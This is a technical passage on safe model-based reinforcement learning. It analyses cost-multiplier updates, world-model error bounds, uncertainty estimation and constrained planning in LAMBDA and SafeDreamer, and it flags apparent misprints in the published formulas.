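| 22 | −3 | 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 | −0.5 × 3 + 0.05 × 9 = −1.05 |
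| 15 | −10 | 0, since 0.5 − 1.0 is negative | −0.25 / 0.2 = −1.25 |

The slope of Ψ matters more than its size because the slope determines how the policy changes. In the upper case, the gradient of Ψ is (λ_k + μΔ) times the gradient of the cost, and λ_k + μΔ is the new multiplier. At a cost of 30, this update already weights the cost gradient by 1.0, twice the old multiplier. At 22, the policy is within the limit, but the weight is still 0.2, which discourages the cost from rising again. At 15, Ψ is constant, so the update pursues reward alone.

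LAMBDA starts with a multiplier of 10⁻⁶ and a penalty coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁹, so cost has almost no influence on the policy at first. If cost exceeds the limit by 50, one gradient step raises the multiplier by 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and 100 such steps per episode raise it by 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. This slow increase may be one reason why LAMBDA incurs so much cost during training.

The published settings for BSRP-Lag contradict each other. Huang and colleagues list a tiny initial penalty coefficient, apparently meant to be 10⁻⁶, but their update formula replaces any value below 1 with 1. If the cost exceeds the limit by 10, the printed formula raises the multiplier by 10 in a single gradient step, while the listed starting value without that floor would raise it by 0.00001. In the first case the multiplier swings with the latest cost estimate, and in the second it builds up over thousands of updates. Anyone who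 reimplements BSRP-Lag from the paper has to resolve this contradiction first.

### How the gradient reaches the actor

LAMBDA differentiates through the world model. Its policy and world model both output normal distributions, and it computes each sample as a mean plus scaled noise. The sampled action therefore varies smoothly with the policy's weights, and the next latent state varies smoothly with the action. This lets LAMBDA use the chain rule to calculate how a predicted cost depends on the actions taken in earlier imagined steps.

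As et al. cut one type of link in this chain by using a stop-gradient to treat each imagined state as fixed when the actor receives it as input. Each action then gets credit or blame only for what follows from it through the model's dynamics. Suppose a left turn brings the robot near a hazard, and it would normally brake two steps later. The gradient for the turn includes the effect of the new position on later costs, but ignores how a slightly different turn would have changed the braking.

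For BSRP-Lag, Huang and colleagues print this loss, where H is the entropy (randomness) of the policy's choices and η is its weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{sg}\big(R^{\lambda}_t\big)+\eta\,\mathrm{H}\big[\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big]-\Psi\big(\operatorname{sg}(C^{\lambda}_t),\lambda_p,\mu\big)$$

The actor loss can't be correct as printed. Minimising it would reduce entropy and increase the cost penalty, the opposite of what the text describes. A bracket that applies the leading minus sign to all three terms would fix this. The stop-gradients are a bigger problem. They block the gradient from both the reward return and the cost return, which leaves only the entropy term, so the actor would learn only to act more randomly.

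The surrounding text instead describes "stochastic backpropagation", which means differentiating through sampled actions and the world model, much as LAMBDA does. The printed loss doesn't match this, because its stop-gradients treat returns as fixed numbers. The main alternative, REINFORCE, also treats returns as fixed, but it multiplies each one by the log-probability of the action, and the printed loss has no such factor. Huang and colleagues built their code on DreamerV3's, so it presumably uses one of these two estimators. If it uses backpropagation, as the text suggests, the stop-gradients are a misprint.

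Backpropagation relies on how predicted cost changes when an action changes slightly. A cost head that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard may be accurate and still have almost no slope on either side, so the critic's cost estimates then have to rise more gradually near the hazard. REINFORCE uses only the values, not their slopes, but its gradient estimates are usually noisier.

### PID control of the multiplier

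Stooke and colleagues observed that the ordinary multiplier update is what engineers call integral control. Because the multiplier is a running total of past excesses, it lags behind the cost. It keeps rising while cost is above the limit and peaks when cost falls to the limit, so it pushes cost well below. The multiplier then falls, and cost rises again. In one task with the four-legged Doggo robot, both oscillated in this way throughout training. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments.

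Their remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard tool in engineering. After each measurement of cost J_k, it sets the multiplier from scratch:

$$\Delta_k=J_k-d \qquad I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+\Delta_k) \qquad D_k=\max(0,\,J_k-J_{k-1})$$

$$\lambda_p=\max\big(0,\;K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D D_k\big)$$

The proportional part responds immediately to the current excess. The integral part is the ordinary multiplier, which is still needed to remove a small excess that would otherwise persist. The derivative part raises the penalty when cost is increasing, even if cost is still below the limit. It ignores decreases, so it never works against an improvement. The three K coefficients set the strength of each part.

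On DoggoGoal2 with a limit of 50, adding proportional control damped the oscillations across a wide range of integral gains and achieved combinations of high return and low violation that the ordinary method did not. A very high integral gain also removed the oscillations, but it reduced the return, apparently because the Lagrange multiplier jumped between extremes and interrupted task learning. Derivative control removed the overshoot on DoggoButton1. Stooke and colleagues show that the augmented Lagrangian's quadratic penalty adds damping similar to that of proportional control, along with an extra term that may not help.

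Later evidence is less favourable to PID control. *Sauté RL* (2022) compared it with an ordinary Lagrangian method based on the policy algorithm TRPO and reports no significant difference, even after substantial tuning. On the paper's car-navigation task, both methods had the same average return. Mean cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the highest-cost 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without. None of these experiments used a world model, so they provide little evidence about how much PID contributes to a Dreamer agent.

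SafeDreamer uses PID control in OSRP-Lag, the variant that combines a multiplier with planning before each action. Huang and colleagues say that they follow Stooke's update, but the algorithm they print adds D_k to the integral where the original adds Δ_k. With a limit of 2 and five episodes, the two versions behave like this:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
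| Integral, original | 8 | 16 | 24 | 22 | 20 |
| Integral, SafeDreamer as printed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The printed integral does not grow while cost stays too high, and it never shrinks, because D_k is never negative. SafeDreamer sets the proportional gain to 0.1, the other two gains to 0.01, and the multiplier's ceiling to 0.1. In an episode without cost, the proportional part contributes −0.2, but an integral of 30 contributes 0.3, so once the integral reaches 30, the multiplier stays at its ceiling for the rest of training. A poor early policy could push the integral that high in one episode, turning the adaptive multiplier into a fixed penalty. This defeats the purpose of the method, so the printed line is probably a mistake, but a reimplementation that copies it would behave differently from Stooke's controller.

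### Imagined cost and real cost

Updating the multiplier requires an estimate of the current policy's cost, which different methods obtain differently. LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag use the λ-returns from imagined rollouts. OSRP-Lag uses the total cost of the episode that the robot has just completed. Real episode cost is also the usual choice for agents without world models. The Safe Policy Optimization library passes it directly to the multiplier update, as described in its *Lagrangian Methods* documentation. The PID controller in OmniSafe, the library used for SafeDreamer's model-free baselines, uses an average over real episodes.

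Imagined cost reflects the latest policy and is available at every gradient step, about 100 times per episode in LAMBDA, whereas a real episode provides one noisy measurement of cost per 1,000 steps.

Its weakness is that errors in the cost model also distort the price. Suppose the real cost is 40 and the limit is 25, but the model predicts only half of every cost. With a multiplier of 0.5 and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the same update rule gives opposite results:

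| Source of the estimate | Estimated cost | Excess | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined rollouts | 20 | −5 | 0 |
| Real episode | 40 | 15 | 2.0 |

The agent's real cost is well over the limit of 25, but the imagined estimate is below it, so the multiplier falls to zero and removes the penalty on cost. If the error persists, training settles where the imagined cost is 25 and the real cost is 50. A multiplier updated from real cost would keep rising until the real cost came down to 25.

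Real cost feedback can't correct every error, though. It raises the penalty multiplier, but the predicted costs still determine which actions are penalised. If the cost head predicts zero cost for a certain kind of hazard, the penalty stays at zero however high the multiplier is. The agent becomes more cautious around the hazards the cost head predicts and continues to hit the others. Real feedback therefore helps most when the model ranks situations correctly by cost but gets the scale wrong.

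Two features of LAMBDA raise the cost it estimates from imagined rollouts. It takes the highest estimate from five plausible models, and it starts its rollouts from states sampled uniformly from the replay buffer. Some of those states come from earlier, less skilled policies and are probably closer to hazards than the current policy would go. How much these features offset an underestimate depends on the task.

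### What a cost limit means in imagination

A limit of 25 applies to a count over a whole episode, whereas the λ-return is a discounted sum that starts partway through one, so the two are on different scales. If the policy incurs a steady cost c per decision, the episode count is c times the number of decisions, while the λ-return from an accurate critic is c/(1 − γ). These are equal only when the episode has 1/(1 − γ) decisions.

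In LAMBDA, an episode has 500 decisions and the cost discount is 0.995, so the λ-return covers the equivalent of 200 decisions. The published equations average the λ-returns over the rollout and compare the result directly with the limit on the episode's total cost. To improve constraint satisfaction, As and colleagues recommend adjusting the cost discount, which makes sense because the discount determines how many decisions' worth of cost the return covers. If the cost per decision were constant, a discount of 0.998 would make the return equal to the episode's total cost.

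SafeDreamer has 250 decisions per episode and a discount of 0.997, so its λ-return covers the equivalent of 333 decisions, more than the episode contains. BSRP-Lag also adds up the λ-returns of the rollout's steps and compares the total with the limit. Huang and colleagues used the sum rather than the average because it brought the policy closer to zero cost. It does so because adding 15 overlapping estimates of the same future makes the limit about 15 times stricter.

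The following table converts each cost limit into the number of unsafe steps per episode at which it starts to constrain the policy. The conversion assumes that the cost is steady, the critic is accurate, and the cost recorded for each decision is the sum of the costs over its repeated simulator steps.

| Setting | Limit | Compared with the limit | Binds at |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA, original tests | 25 | Average λ-return | 62.5 unsafe steps |
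| LAMBDA, rerun in the SafeDreamer paper | 2 | Average λ-return | 2.5 unsafe steps |
| BSRP-Lag, if it averaged | 2 | Average λ-return | 1.5 unsafe steps |
| BSRP-Lag, as tested | 2 | Sum of 15 λ-returns | 0.1 unsafe steps |

These figures are rough. LAMBDA's measured costs in its original tests were between 9 and 23, far below 62.5, so its pessimistic estimates or details of its code must have made it stricter than the equations imply. Even so, a nominal limit of 2 appears to be much stricter for BSRP-Lag than for LAMBDA, allowing about one unsafe step in ten episodes compared with 25. Some of SafeDreamer's advantage in final cost may therefore come from a tighter target rather than better predictions or a better world model.

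SafeDreamer's planner instead averages the predicted cost per step over its planning horizon and multiplies the result by the episode length, which puts the estimate on the same scale as the cost limit.

The small prediction errors that make a limit of zero impractical for SafeDreamer's planner also affect BSRP-Lag's multiplier. If the estimated cost always stays slightly above zero, it always exceeds the limit, so the multiplier can only rise, even when the robot is perfectly safe. Huang and colleagues report that BSRP-Lag works with a limit of zero on some tasks but needs more data to converge. A limit of 2 leaves only a little room for error. Under the same assumptions as the table, a constant false prediction of 0.0004 per decision would be enough to reach it.

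They also varied the cost limit for BSRP-Lag, training for 8 million steps on SafetyPointGoal1 and 4 million on SafetyPointGoal2. On both tasks, a lower limit brought the final cost closer to zero. On SafetyPointGoal1, it also tended to reduce the reward.

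## Model error and LAMBDA's use of uncertainty

LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag limit a policy's imagined cost. The real cost can be higher, and training tends to widen the gap. This is because a policy can score well in the world model either by being good or by exploiting the model's errors, and the policy update favours both equally. Researchers call the exploitation of these errors model exploitation.

### Why training finds the model's mistakes

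Choosing the policy with the highest estimated return is enough to produce an overestimate. Suppose 100 policies would each earn a real return of 10, and the model's estimates have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5, but the chosen policy will earn only 10. A cost limit favors underestimates in the same way. If 100 policies all have a real cost of 40 and the limit is 25, the only ones that pass are those whose cost the model underestimates by at least 15.

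*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that when the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, any model that treats some unequal policies as equal must also reverse some other pair, unless it gives every policy the same value. This holds even if the agent is restricted to nearly optimal policies. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and the reversals may be tiny.

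Rare costs make exploitation worse, partly because the model has few examples of them. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes an agent that almost never takes the action leading to a bad region. Errors about that region barely affect the training loss, so the model can assign a reward of 20 to a state whose real reward is negative, and a policy trained in this model will go directly to that state.

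The effect of a model error also depends on its direction. A hazard that the model misses looks like a safe shortcut, so training moves the policy towards it, whereas a false alarm makes the policy stay away. Training on real collisions eventually corrects the missed hazards, but only after the robot has hit them.

Recent work on other world models describes similar failures. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports that world models predict physically impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong, most often in states with poor data coverage. *WoVR* (2026), a method for training robot policies in imagination, addresses long rollouts that end in an imagined success when the real robot would have failed. It starts rollouts near the decisive moments, so the model has less to predict before reaching them. A safe agent could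 start some rollouts just before recorded near misses for the same reason.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) gives an extreme case from a simulated driving task. To make the car as safe as possible, an optimiser chose both the car's actions and small disturbances to the model's latent states. Without a rule that kept the latent states close to the training data, the imagined car avoided failure even from states that were actually unsafe. Ordinary policy training can't alter latent states directly, so this is a harsher test than a Dreamer agent faces.

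Exploitation of model errors isn't always large. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a planner that adjusts its actions by following gradients through a world model. Its predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on Acrobot Swingup, where the task is to swing up a two-link pendulum. The paper suggests that the planner's short prediction horizon and constant replanning helped. However, this task has no rare hazards that the model could fail to predict.

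### A bound on the difference between imagined and real cost

The simulation lemma, a classic result, bounds the error in the model's cost estimate. It uses total variation to measure prediction error, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose the model's next-state distribution is within total variation e of the true distribution for every state and action, and each step's cost is between 0 and C. Assume for now that the model also assigns the correct cost to each state.

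Let V(s) be the real discounted cost return of a policy from state s, and let V̂(s) be the model's version. The cost of the current step is the same in both and cancels out, so the difference comes from the future. Adding and subtracting the same term splits it in two:

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big]$$

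Here P is the real next-state distribution and P̂ is the model's. The left-hand bracket compares the same function V under two distributions. V lies between 0 and C/(1 − γ), so moving a share e of the probability can change its average by at most eC/(1 − γ). The remaining term is at most γD, where D is the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. Together, these give:

$$D\le\frac{\gamma e C}{1-\gamma}+\gamma D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D\le\frac{\gamma e C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

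With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, an error of e = 0.001 per step can change the cost estimate by up to 9.9, nearly 10% of the largest possible cost return of 100. If the cost head is also wrong by up to ε per step, the bound grows by ε/(1 − γ), so an error of 0.01 adds 1.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this argument overcounts. It lets the model misplace a fresh share e of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. In fact, the real and imagined state distributions still overlap by at least (1 − e)^t after t steps. Using this overlap gives a smaller bound:

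$$D\le\frac{C}{1-\gamma}-\frac{C}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

| Prediction error e | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The table uses γ = 0.99 and C = 1, so any value above 100 is meaningless. No general bound based on e alone can be smaller than Lobel and Parr's, because one case reaches it exactly. In terms of cost, that case is a robot stuck against a hazard forever, while its model predicts a chance e of escaping at each step. With e = 0.001, the real cost return is 100 and the imagined cost return is 91.

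*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this bound to derive a safe horizon. With e = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, ruling out policy reversals larger than 1 on both sides requires an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of at most about 33 steps. SafeDreamer's discount of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps.

### Why the bound is loose and hard to check

The bound has to hold even for a model that errs in every state, always in the direction that changes cost the most. Most real errors are less harmful. For example, if the model slightly misplaces a distant pillar, the predicted cost of the robot's current route may not change.

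Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, measured how loose a related bound is. Theirs separates errors in the predicted next state from errors in the predicted reward:

$$|J-\hat J|\le\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

J and Ĵ are the real and imagined returns, and the two ε terms are the largest errors per step. The L terms measure how sharply the next state (L_f), the reward (L_r) and the policy's action (L_π) can change when their inputs change slightly. The bound held in all 525 simulated test cases, but in the median case it was about 65 times larger than the actual gap. In a few cases the bound almost equaled the gap.

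All of these tests had deterministic dynamics. The bound requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1, which roughly means that small differences between two situations must fade over time. The bound gives no limit for a collision cost, because that cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard and so has no finite L_r.

In a synthetic environment, Timor and colleagues also found that ten times as many samples cut the reward model's error by about 89% but the dynamics model's by only 22%. If a cost head improved as quickly as the reward model, the bottleneck would be predicting where the robot will go rather than recognising an unsafe state. But a cost head probably learns more slowly, because most of a safe robot's steps have a cost of zero, whereas rewards in this environment varied from state to state. Timor and colleagues also proved that with REINFORCE, more rollouts average out random errors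 in rewards but not a systematic bias, which is the kind of error a cost head makes if it always misses one type of hazard.

For a Dreamer agent, e is almost impossible to measure. The condition covers every state and action, including those the agent has never tried, but recorded data can only show the average error on those it has tried. The latent state also has no true value to compare with, because the encoder that produces it is learned.

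Total variation is also a strict measure for these models. Two normal distributions with the same spread and centres two standard deviations apart have a total variation of 0.68. For the deterministic memory, any mismatch gives a total variation of 1, even if it makes no practical difference.

With SafeDreamer's discount and C = 1, the bound on the cost error stays below the cost limit of 2 used in its image tasks only if e is below about 0.00002. Training does not push the model to this accuracy, because DreamerV3's loss ignores mismatches between predicted and encoded codes below 1 nat (a unit of information). By Pinsker's inequality, a mismatch of 1 nat guarantees only that the total variation is at most 0.71.

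### Deep SPI's conditions for safe improvement

Delgrange and colleagues limit how far each update can move the policy, so the model does not have to be accurate everywhere. In safe policy improvement (SPI), "safe" means that the new policy does not perform substantially worse than the old one. This definition does not limit costs, so a robot that crashes constantly meets it as long as its return does not fall.

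Their main condition concerns the probability of each action in each state. An update may multiply it by at most a factor C, which must be smaller than 1/γ, and by at least 2 − C. With γ = 0.99, no probability may change by more than about 1% of its value. The encoder must stay fixed during the update, and nearby latent states must behave similarly. Under these conditions:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\text{new})-J_{\text{real}}(\text{old})\;\ge\; J_{\text{model}}(\text{new})-J_{\text{model}}(\text{old})-\zeta$$

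$$\zeta=T\Big(\frac{L_R}{\gamma}+K L_P\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{1/\rho-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

A policy update that improves performance in imagination by more than ζ therefore also improves real performance. T is the average episode length, K reflects how sharply values vary across the latent space, and ρ is the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability. L_R and L_P are the average errors in predicted rewards and next latent states on the old policy's data. Unlike e, these averages can be estimated from recorded experience.

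The guarantee is still very weak for episodes as long as Safety Gym's. With T = 1,000, γ = 0.99, ρ = 1.005, perfect next-state predictions and an average reward error of 0.001, ζ is about 302, but the discounted return cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, replaces the strict limit with PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive for large changes without forbidding them. PPO commonly allows changes of 10% or 20%, well beyond what the theorem permits at γ = 0.99. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher than both PPO and a version of PPO that used the same prediction losses without restricting how those losses change the policy. However, DeepSPI trains its policy on real experience and uses the world model only to shape the latent state. DreamSPI, the variant that trains its policy in imagination, had a lower median score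 than the baselines. Delgrange and colleagues think this is because it discards old data, which Dreamer agents keep.

Deep SPI also examines how an encoder can treat two different situations as the same. In a small maze, two corridors ended in cells where going up was very good in one and disastrous in the other. While the agent always went right, the cells had equal value and PPO's encoder gave them the same representation, so PPO could do no better than keep going right, for a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI learned to distinguish the cells and reached about 8. A world model could merge a safe corner with a dangerous one in the same way if the agent's current policy never takes an action that reveals the difference.

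### How LAMBDA estimates uncertainty

LAMBDA estimates where the world model might be wrong, rather than restricting how far the policy moves. It does this by drawing several plausible versions of the model. The agent presumably has enough data where these versions agree, and has epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from lack of data, where they disagree.

To produce these versions, As and colleagues use Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian (SWAG). During training, a network's weights keep moving around among values that fit the data about equally well. SWAG records snapshots of the weights and fits a normal distribution to them. This distribution serves as an approximate posterior, a description of which weights are plausible given the data. The procedure has five steps:

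1. After the first 500 updates, LAMBDA adds a snapshot of the world model's weights to a running average every 200 updates.
2. For each policy update, it draws five sets of weights from the fitted distribution, which gives five world models.
3. From each of 1,600 recorded states, every model imagines 15 decisions under the same policy.
4. LAMBDA computes the λ-returns for reward and cost along each rollout.
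5. It keeps the highest reward estimate and, separately, the highest cost estimate. These values train the critics and the policy, and the cost estimate also updates the Lagrange multiplier.

SWAG is usually applied to a fixed dataset, with snapshots of the model's weights taken near the end of training. LAMBDA's data change as the agent learns, so As and colleagues discount old snapshots by a factor of 0.8. If the discount is applied once per snapshot, the latest five account for about two-thirds of the total weighting and span roughly ten episodes. A learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls helps the model's weights reach more varied values. As and colleagues chose SWAG because it needs less memory and computation than an ensemble of separately trained models, which the later method ActSafe uses.

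### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

Taking both maximums approximates this problem, in which 𝒫 is the set of plausible models:

$$\max_{\pi}\max_{p\in\mathcal P} J(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,p)\le d$$

Optimism about reward makes the agent try behaviour that might earn high reward, and pessimism about cost makes it avoid behaviour that even one plausible model predicts is too dangerous. Yarden As and colleagues argue that an agent would act dangerously with only optimism and explore too little with only pessimism.

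Suppose the five models give these estimates for the same policy, with a limit of 25:

| Model | Reward estimate | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 18 |
| 2 | 17 | 22 |
| 3 | 12 | 31 |
| 4 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 16 | 24 |
| Average | 14.8 | 23 |
| LAMBDA uses | 17 | 31 |

The average predicted cost is 2 below the limit, but LAMBDA uses the predicted cost of 31, which is 6 above it. With a multiplier of 0.5 and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, using the average would lower the multiplier to 0.3, while LAMBDA raises it to 1.1. LAMBDA also takes the reward of 17 from a different model than the cost of 31.

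The effect can build up over training because the critics learn from the selected estimates. The next estimates then include critic predictions that are already too high, and LAMBDA takes the maximum again.

The maximum also depends on chance, because each model generates a random rollout, so five identical models would still give five different results. This makes the agent more cautious about cost, but it also makes the agent value lucky outcomes when estimating reward, and more data would never remove this randomness.

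### What the ablations show

As and colleagues compared LAMBDA with a "greedy" version that averages the trajectories of five sampled models. LAMBDA found safer policies with higher returns and generally learned from less data. The greedy version failed to solve the button-pressing task, PointButton1. They reported the comparison as learning curves, without summary scores.

This experiment removes optimism and pessimism together, so it can't show how much each contributes. In a second ablation, which removed the cost term but kept the optimistic reward, the agent matched LAMBDA's return on PointButton1, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. This suggests that the greedy version failed on PointButton1 because it explored too little. Neither ablation shows how much pessimism reduces cost. Measuring that would require testing LAMBDA with the highest reward estimate and the average cost estimate.

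### Why five samples do not guarantee safety

Yarden As and colleagues assume that the set of plausible models contains the true one. Even if it does, the constraint protects the agent only if LAMBDA finds the worst model in the set, and its five random samples may not include that model.

If SWAG's distribution were perfect, the real cost would behave like another draw from it. The real cost and the five estimates would each be equally likely to be the highest, so the real cost would exceed all five estimates one time in six, or about 17% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take 19 samples. If the estimates followed a normal distribution with only half the correct spread, the real cost would exceed all five about 29% of the time.

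Theoretical guarantees rely on more than a maximum over samples. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) extends its safety guarantee to learned costs, but it assumes a calibrated model, meaning one whose stated uncertainty reliably covers its errors. It also increases the predicted cost according to that uncertainty. LAMBDA does not check whether SWAG's spread is wide enough to cover the model's errors.

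Sampling more models would not correct errors that they all share. SWAG's snapshots come from a single training run, with the same data and architecture. If the robot has never encountered a hazard, nothing in the data trains any snapshot to predict it, and all five models may predict no cost in that area. If one of them also predicts a high reward there, the robot enters the area because LAMBDA is optimistic about reward.

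The five models also share one cost critic, which supplies most of each cost estimate. The critic receives different inputs when the models' rollouts end in different latent states, but if it underestimates costs far in the future, it does so for all five models.

### Why agreement in imagination can mislead

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement between models reveals errors in Dreamer's RSSM. They trained world models on four simulated control tasks and added five networks that each predicted the next latent state. Disagreement between these networks was a good sign of uncertainty about a single step. But over 50-step rollouts, it could shrink while the prediction moved further from reality.

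The imagined rollouts tended to drift back towards familiar parts of the latent space, where the networks' predictions were similar. When those parts corresponded to high rewards, the model overestimated returns. Berger and colleagues did not test costs, but the familiar parts for a fairly safe agent are mostly free of hazards, so its imagined rollouts might drift away from hazards in the same way. Even the highest of five cost estimates would then be too low. The problem may be smaller in LAMBDA, because its rollouts are shorter and it uses SWAG rather than an ensemble.

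Ensembles can also fail to disagree. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) added an ensemble to a Dreamer agent that had to escape three predators in a simple game. The ensemble's members quickly settled on nearly identical predictions, and removing their disagreement from the algorithm made little difference. Wong suggests training the members separately on different episodes.

Wong's main idea was to track several possible latent states at once. In Wong's environment, predators switched at random between chasing the agent and cutting it off. A single normal distribution tends to average these two behaviors into one that never happens. Tracking two latent states improved the score by 4.5%, from −9.21 to −8.79, where 0 is perfect. This helps with random events in the environment, such as an obstacle that may turn left or right, but it doesn't help the agent detect what its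 model has failed to learn.

Versions that followed more possibilities and kept the most promising ones scored much worse, at −26.84 and −53.78. Wong attributes this to the critic, which was still inaccurate early in training and gave high values to unrealistic rollouts that the algorithm then selected. LAMBDA runs a similar risk by taking the maximum over reward estimates, although it chooses among only five.

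In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much experience supports a prediction instead of how varied the predictions are. Their model, LucidWM, can make a confident prediction and still indicate that the combination of state and action was rare in its experience. During training, a penalty lowers the model's estimate of its supporting evidence, except where recorded transitions back it up. Doubt is the share of each prediction without such support, and trust is roughly one minus doubt. Trust is multiplied across the steps of a rollout, so ten steps at 90% trust leave about 35%.

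In a test on 20 real falls, LucidWM gave a warning before every fall, while the usual measure, the spread of the predicted distribution, gave none. In a navigation task, using trust to guide actions cut the steps to the goal from 362 to 190.

LucidWM has no cost limit. When it chooses actions, it cautiously counts rewards from untrusted steps as zero. Counting costs from those steps as zero would be unsafe because it would assume the steps are harmless, so a safe version would have to treat them as possibly dangerous.

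## SafeDreamer's planning at decision time

LAMBDA deals with model error while training its policy, whereas two of SafeDreamer's variants deal with it when the robot acts. Before each action, they search over action sequences in the world model, starting from the latest camera image, and execute only the first action of the chosen sequence. A mistake about what happens ten decisions ahead does less harm this way, because the robot will have new images and a new plan by then. Huang and colleagues call the basic variant online safety-reward planning (OSRP). The other, OSRP-Lag, also uses a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier.

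### One decision, step by step

Both variants use the constrained cross-entropy method, which Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu introduced in 2018. It tries out random action sequences, keeps the best ones and concentrates the next round of sampling around them. In SafeDreamer's image tasks, a decision goes as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current image into a latent state.
2. The planner draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from a normal distribution. Every action in the sequence has its own mean and standard deviation, and the standard deviations start at 1.
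3. The world model imagines the result of each sequence and predicts its rewards and costs.
4. The planner ranks the sequences and keeps the best few, called the elites.
5. It sets each mean and standard deviation to those of the elites.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has done six rounds, draws one sequence from the final distribution, and executes the first action for four simulator steps.

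If the elites' values for the first steering action are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the next round samples that action with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the search narrows quickly.

The planner imagines 3,000 sequences, or 45,000 steps, for each decision. Choosing actions for an episode of 250 decisions therefore takes about 11 million imagined steps, nearly as many as LAMBDA uses per episode to train its policy.

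Refitting can fail when there are two good routes. If half the elite sequences steer left around a pillar and half steer right, their mean goes straight into it. The next round usually corrects this, since sequences close to the mean now have a high predicted cost. There is no such check after the last round, because the planner randomly samples a new sequence and takes the executed action from it without predicting that sequence's cost.

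### Two ways to rank the sequences

The ranking in step 4 depends on how many sequences pass a safety test. If enough pass, the planner ranks only those sequences, using estimated reward. If too few pass, it ranks all the sequences by predicted cost alone, lowest first. Huang and colleagues do not give the required number. The OmniSafe (2023) library has its own constrained cross-entropy planner, which requires at least as many safe sequences as there are elites.

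Here is an example with five sequences, a cost limit of 2 and two elites. The scaled cost is the predicted cost extrapolated proportionally to a 1,000-step episode.

| Sequence | Estimated reward | Predicted cost over 15 decisions | Scaled cost | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1.00 | 66.7 | No |
| B | 10 | 0.05 | 3.3 | No |
| C | 9 | 0.02 | 1.3 | Yes |
| D | 7 | 0.01 | 0.7 | Yes |
| E | 4 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

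If the planner requires three safe sequences, it ranks C, D and E by reward, and the elites are C and D. If it requires four, it ranks all five by cost, and the elites are E and D.

When the robot is already inside a hazard, every sequence includes some unsafe steps and fails the safety test. The planner then ranks sequences by cost, which favors the quickest way out and ignores the goal. Once enough sequences pass again, it goes back to maximizing reward.

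### The safety test

The test scales the predicted cost over the horizon of H = 15 decisions up to a whole episode of length L:

$$\hat J_c=\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,t-1}c_t \qquad\text{safe if}\quad \hat J_c<d$$

The discount of 0.997 hardly matters here, since it reduces the weight of a collision on the last step by only 4%. The value of L matters more, but Huang and colleagues define it only as the episode length, which could mean 1,000 simulator steps or 250 decisions. OmniSafe sets L to 1,000. SafeDreamer may well do the same, since several people worked on both projects, but we can't be sure because OmniSafe's planner is separate code.

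| Quantity | L = 1,000 | L = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled cost of one certain collision | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| Predicted cost over 15 decisions that reaches a limit of 2 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Constant error per decision that reaches a limit of 2 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Predicted cost over 15 decisions that reaches a limit of 25 | 0.375 | 1.5 |

With a limit of 2, a sequence with one certain collision fails whether the length L is 1,000 or 250. Even a 3% chance of one unsafe step fails a sequence when L is 1,000, as does a 12% chance when L is 250. With Safety Gym's usual limit of 25, the planner would reject a certain collision if L were 1,000 but accept it if L were 250. If the recorded cost of a decision is the sum of the costs of its four simulator steps, 250 is the correct multiplier, and 1,000 makes the test four times too strict.

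The scaling treats the next 15 decisions as typical of the whole episode, so the planner limits the rate of cost without tracking how much has already accumulated. After 900 steps, it applies the same limit to the last 100 whether the robot has avoided every hazard or has already exceeded the episode's cost limit.

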